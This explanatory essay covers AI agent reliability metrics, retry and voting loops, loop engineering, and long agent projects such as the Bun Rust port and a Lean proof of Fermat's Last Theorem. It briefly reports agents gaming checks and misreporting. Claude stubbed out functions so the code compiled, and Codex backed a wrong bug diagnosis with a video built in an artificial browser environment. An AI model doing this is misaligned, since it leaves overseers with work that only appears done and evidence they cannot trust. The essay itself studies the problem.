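Reliability can mean that a system succeeds often on average, succeeds every time, or detects its own failures. Pass@1 measures the average success rate. Pass^k is the probability that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass^k is $p^k$.

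*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights with a 70 percent success rate. Its pass@3 is about 97 percent, but its pass^3 is 34.3 percent.

The gap can be even wider in practice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes in 20 |
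|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.89% | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.35% | 10.93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.79% | 22.00% |

The older GPT-5.2 never solved 77 of the tasks, solved 44 every time, and solved the other 386 only sometimes. A loop could help most on those 386, if there were a way to tell which attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58.31 percent, but second on pass^20, which measures success on all 20 attempts, at 46.89 percent. If it had the same chance of solving every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so it must solve nearly half the tasks almost every time and do much worse on the rest.

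Two hypothetical agents illustrate how a loop handles consistent and random failures. Both solve 50 percent of tasks on average, but the steady agent always solves the same half, while the erratic one has an even chance on every task. The loop allows one independent retry and uses a check that is always correct.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass@1 with the loop | pass^3 with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
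| Steady | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic | 50% | 12.5% | 75% | 42% |

The loop doesn't improve the steady agent. It makes the erratic agent much better on average, but the erratic agent is still less likely than the steady one to solve the same task three times in a row.

A loop can also raise average success while making failures harder to notice, because some retries replace a reported failure with a wrong answer that passes the check. If the check misses half of the erratic agent's wrong answers, one retry raises its average success from 50 to 62.5 percent. The share of failures that the loop reports, however, falls from half to a sixth.

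*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this ability to anticipate failure as a separate property, predictability. It measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether that confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right. The paper finds that reliability has improved less than capability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely improved on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

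### Twenty steps in a row

If a job has 20 steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time, and all of them must succeed, the whole job succeeds only $0.95^{20}$, or 36 percent, of the time. Suppose now that a check catches a share $d$ of the failed steps, and that one retry of a caught failure succeeds with probability $r$. For $n$ steps, the chance that all succeed is

$$\big(p + (1-p)\,d\,r\big)^n$$

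| Check and retry at each step | $d$ | $r$ | One step succeeds | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | | | 95% | 36% |
| Perfect check, independent retry | 1 | 0.95 | 99.75% | 95% |
| Check misses half the errors | 0.5 | 0.95 | 97.4% | 59% |
| Perfect check, retry works half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 97.5% | 60% |
| A failed step always fails again | 1 | 0 | 95% | 36% |

Because $d$ and $r$ are multiplied, the loop repairs nothing if the check never detects failures or the retries never succeed.

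The position of the check also matters. If a perfect check runs only at the end, and the loop repeats the whole job once if it fails, the success rate is 59 percent and the average job takes about 33 steps. Checking every step raises the success rate to 95 percent and lowers the average to about 21 steps, not counting the checks themselves. A loop that restarts the whole job would need up to seven complete attempts to reach 95 percent.

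This arithmetic assumes, among other things, that the check never rejects good work. If it rejects a tenth of correct steps and the loop then uses whatever the second attempt produces, the 95 percent falls to 86 percent. The arithmetic also assumes that the retry is independent of the failure, which it may not be because of anchoring or a consistent misreading of the task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports failures that recur across attempts in one category of analytical tasks, where 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right. That figure alone doesn't show that a retry is useless, because one or two of the three attempts could still have succeeded.

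The formula also assumes that a failed step changes nothing. With real tools, an action can succeed even though the agent receives an error, for example when a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent then retries, it pays twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), an agent that retried after every error completed about 58 percent of its tasks. An agent that first checked whether the action had already happened, and retried only if it seemed necessary, completed about 72 percent. An agent that checked but never retried completed about 80 percent. The paper treats the last two results as comparable, so they don't prove that retrying did harm, but checking clearly contributed more than retrying.

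### How errors spread in real runs

Real steps are not independent either. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which annotators had marked the first mistake. A wrong step made the next step about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs, and in 38.5 percent it never detected the error.

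These findings mean that multiplying the average success rates of the steps can underestimate a long job's chance of success. Some mistakes are recoverable, so one wrong step does not always make the job fail. Errors also cluster, which leaves more runs error-free for a given average error rate. But once a run has gone wrong, its chances are much worse than the average suggests.

The runs also show that $d$ and $r$ can fail separately. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because compilers, tests and other tools exposed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck.

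Asking another model to find the mistake worked poorly. Of six frontier models used as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the best identified the first mistake in 26.8 percent of software-engineering runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues then trained a small model, Scout, on the annotated runs. When Scout chose among several runs by the same agent, success rose from the single-run rate of 81.8 percent to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on SWE-bench. Part of these gains comes from having more candidates. Scout also chose better than the frontier models did, which is stronger evidence that it judges runs well.

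### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested error correction at every step by having GPT-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 ($2^{20}-1$) moves.

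The MAKER system makes separate calls for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the new position. MAKER has no checker to identify the right move, so it repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It also discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because these tend to come from confused reasoning.

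If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, the chance of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

With $k=1$ this is $p^s$. In the 20-step example, a lead of two votes raises the success rate from 36 to 95 percent but takes about 2.2 calls per step. A perfect check with one retry raises it about as much with 1.05 calls per step. Over a million steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two gives a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, while a lead of three gives 99.9 percent.

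Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes, and the system completed every move correctly. The errors were close to independent. In two earlier runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step was wrong both times. However, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, so the errors weren't completely independent. Accepting long or badly formatted replies would have made the first two votes both wrong on more steps.

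The result shows that a cheap model can carry out an extremely long plan if something corrects each step. It is less informative about programming because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and every step had one correct answer, which made it easy to vote by counting identical replies. Two correct programs rarely match, and voting fails if the model prefers the same wrong answer every time. Step size is also critical because, in their analysis, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each call has to make.

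### Loops around a whole agent

Most work with coding agents has no such fixed list of steps. In 2026, many programmers instead began to put a loop around the entire agent, a practice that became known as loop engineering. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, distinguishes it from the loop of tool calls inside every coding agent. The outer loop starts when the agent stops:

```
while the goal check fails and budget remains:
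    run the agent with the goal and the saved notes
    save what is done and what is left
```

The program may continue the same conversation, add a message, or start a new agent. Without the saved notes, continuing this way would resemble the whole-job restarts in the arithmetic above. Keeping finished work makes it more like retrying single steps, if that work is correct.

In *Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) argues that programmers should design the system that prompts the agent instead of writing each prompt. This system is a loop that finds work, assigns it, checks it, records the result and chooses the next job. Osmani lists five parts: scheduled runs, separate working copies of the code, written project knowledge, connections to other tools, and subagents that check each other's work. The loop also needs a memory outside the conversation, which can be a plain text file.

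These parts used to require custom scripts, but Codex and Claude Code now include them. In Claude Code, `/loop` repeats a prompt at intervals, while `/goal` keeps the agent working until a written condition holds, such as all the tests in a folder passing. After every turn, a separate small model checks whether the condition holds, so the agent doesn't evaluate its own work. Osmani advocates the practice but says it is still early, calls himself sceptical and warns about token costs.

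Ronacher doubts the quality of the code that such loops produce, and he has had little success with them on code he cares about. In his experience, models react to a local failure by adding a local defence, such as a fallback for bad data, when the better fix is to make the bad data impossible. A loop repeats this habit, so the program appears more robust but becomes harder to understand. Checking for a goal such as "all tests pass" wouldn't reveal this problem.

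He also thinks that loops already work very well for some jobs, including porting code to another language, performance experiments and security scans. Most of these either transform existing code or produce results that nobody has to maintain. He thinks the check has to be good enough to guide another round, but doesn't have to be objective. The two essays disagree more about whether a programmer should accept lasting code without understanding it than about whether loops can finish work. Both rely on experience, not measurements.

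Other practitioners worry more about the check. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, points out that tests protect only the behaviour a team already understands. His loop can edit ordinary code and add new checks, but it can't change the existing tests, sample requests or scoring rules. It can propose changes to some other files, but a person must approve them.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu describes why an agent's own evidence may not be enough. He asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. It named the wrong one and supplied a convincing video of the program working before that change and failing after it. A loop that accepted the video as proof would have stopped with the wrong answer. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he discovered that Codex had built an artificial browser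 environment to produce the video.

### Three long projects

Most of what is known about the longest successful projects comes from the people who ran them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving a large program to another programming language. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* documents a computer-checked proof from August 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that reproduced the proof.

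| | Bun port | Fermat, August run | Fermat, later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Main check | Existing test suite | Lean proof checker | Lean proof checker |
| Direction during the run | One engineer watching and changing the loops | Occasional comments on priorities | 19 automatic reminders |
| Output tokens | 690 million | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |

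### Bun: a port with an existing test suite

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and Sumner wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. The job was unusually suitable for a loop because the old program was a complete working specification, and its tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against the new version. On one platform the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

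Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then ran about 50 workflows, most of them loops. Typically, one agent made a change, two others checked it for faults in separate conversations, and another applied the corrections. The workflows translated the files, worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then repaired failing tests. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

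Sumner's direction mattered throughout. When the goal was to make the code compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty stubs, which compiled but did nothing. Agents sharing a copy of the code also ran Git commands that interfered with each other's changes. Sumner responded by changing the workflows' instructions rather than correcting the code himself. Before accepting the result, he read parts of the old and new code side by side and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

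The final version passed the whole suite on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted, but it still introduced 19 known regressions. In one, a Zig assertion also performed a necessary update. Release builds omit its Rust counterpart, so the update happened only in debug builds. In another, a leftover placeholder reduced the number of filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit some real projects exceeded. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

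The model use before the merge cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand, but nobody did this for comparison. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model.

### Fermat: a proof checker at every step

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any integer $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. The agents had to write the known argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

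The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.9 percent chance of being right and nothing checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects an invalid proof immediately, so an error requires another attempt but does not pass into later work. This is the closest a large project has come to the perfect check in the chain calculation.

Lean can't check whether a statement expresses what its author intended, or whether an unproved statement is true. So other agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before working on it, which caught several false ones early. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and two external checkers verified the proof.

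The only mathematics people wrote during the August run was the one-line goal, but the agents built on a lot of earlier human work. They used Mathlib, followed a published version of Wiles's argument, and adapted 106 files from two existing projects.

Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic explained in its September announcement that the agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements and shows which ones still need proofs. This comparison suggests that shared memory was important, but it wasn't a controlled test. Work from the failed attempts also supplied about 7 percent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

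The later run had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing it. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which coordinated through a general-purpose database. Their proof was a seventh as long as the original. But the agents started with 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 proved lemmas from the August run. They also used a newer model. The run shows that general tools can be enough to complete the proof, but its shorter length can't be credited to the tools or the size of the team.

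Neither account gives a full cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, output alone would cost about $240,000 for the August run, which used an unreleased model, and $80,000 for the later one. Input could add a lot, since output made up less than 1 percent of all tokens processed in the Bun port.

### What a single success leaves open

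All three projects succeeded, but a method that works only one time in 20 will sometimes work on the first try. By the usual 5 percent standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Companies also choose which projects to publicise. These accounts show that such work is possible, but we can't use them to estimate pass@1 for projects of this kind, let alone pass^k.

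They also don't show how much the loop itself contributed. The Bun port combined a new model, a huge test suite, two reviewers for every change and an attentive engineer. A single agent with the same tests might have needed more time but less money, or might have failed. The Next Web reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, which gives some sense of scale, but a comparison with human work doesn't show whether one arrangement of agents is better than another.

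Companies have run such comparisons on smaller projects. In July 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor asked an old and a new team of agents to rebuild the SQLite database, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the new team passed 80 percent of a hidden test suite in four hours, while the old one had so much trouble that Cursor paused it before its second hour. This is good evidence that the team's organisation mattered on this task, though Cursor designed both teams.

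Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared agent teams with single agents on building web applications, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, but only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort, showed a statistically significant difference in score. Vals AI suggests raising a single agent's reasoning effort as an alternative to paying for a team.
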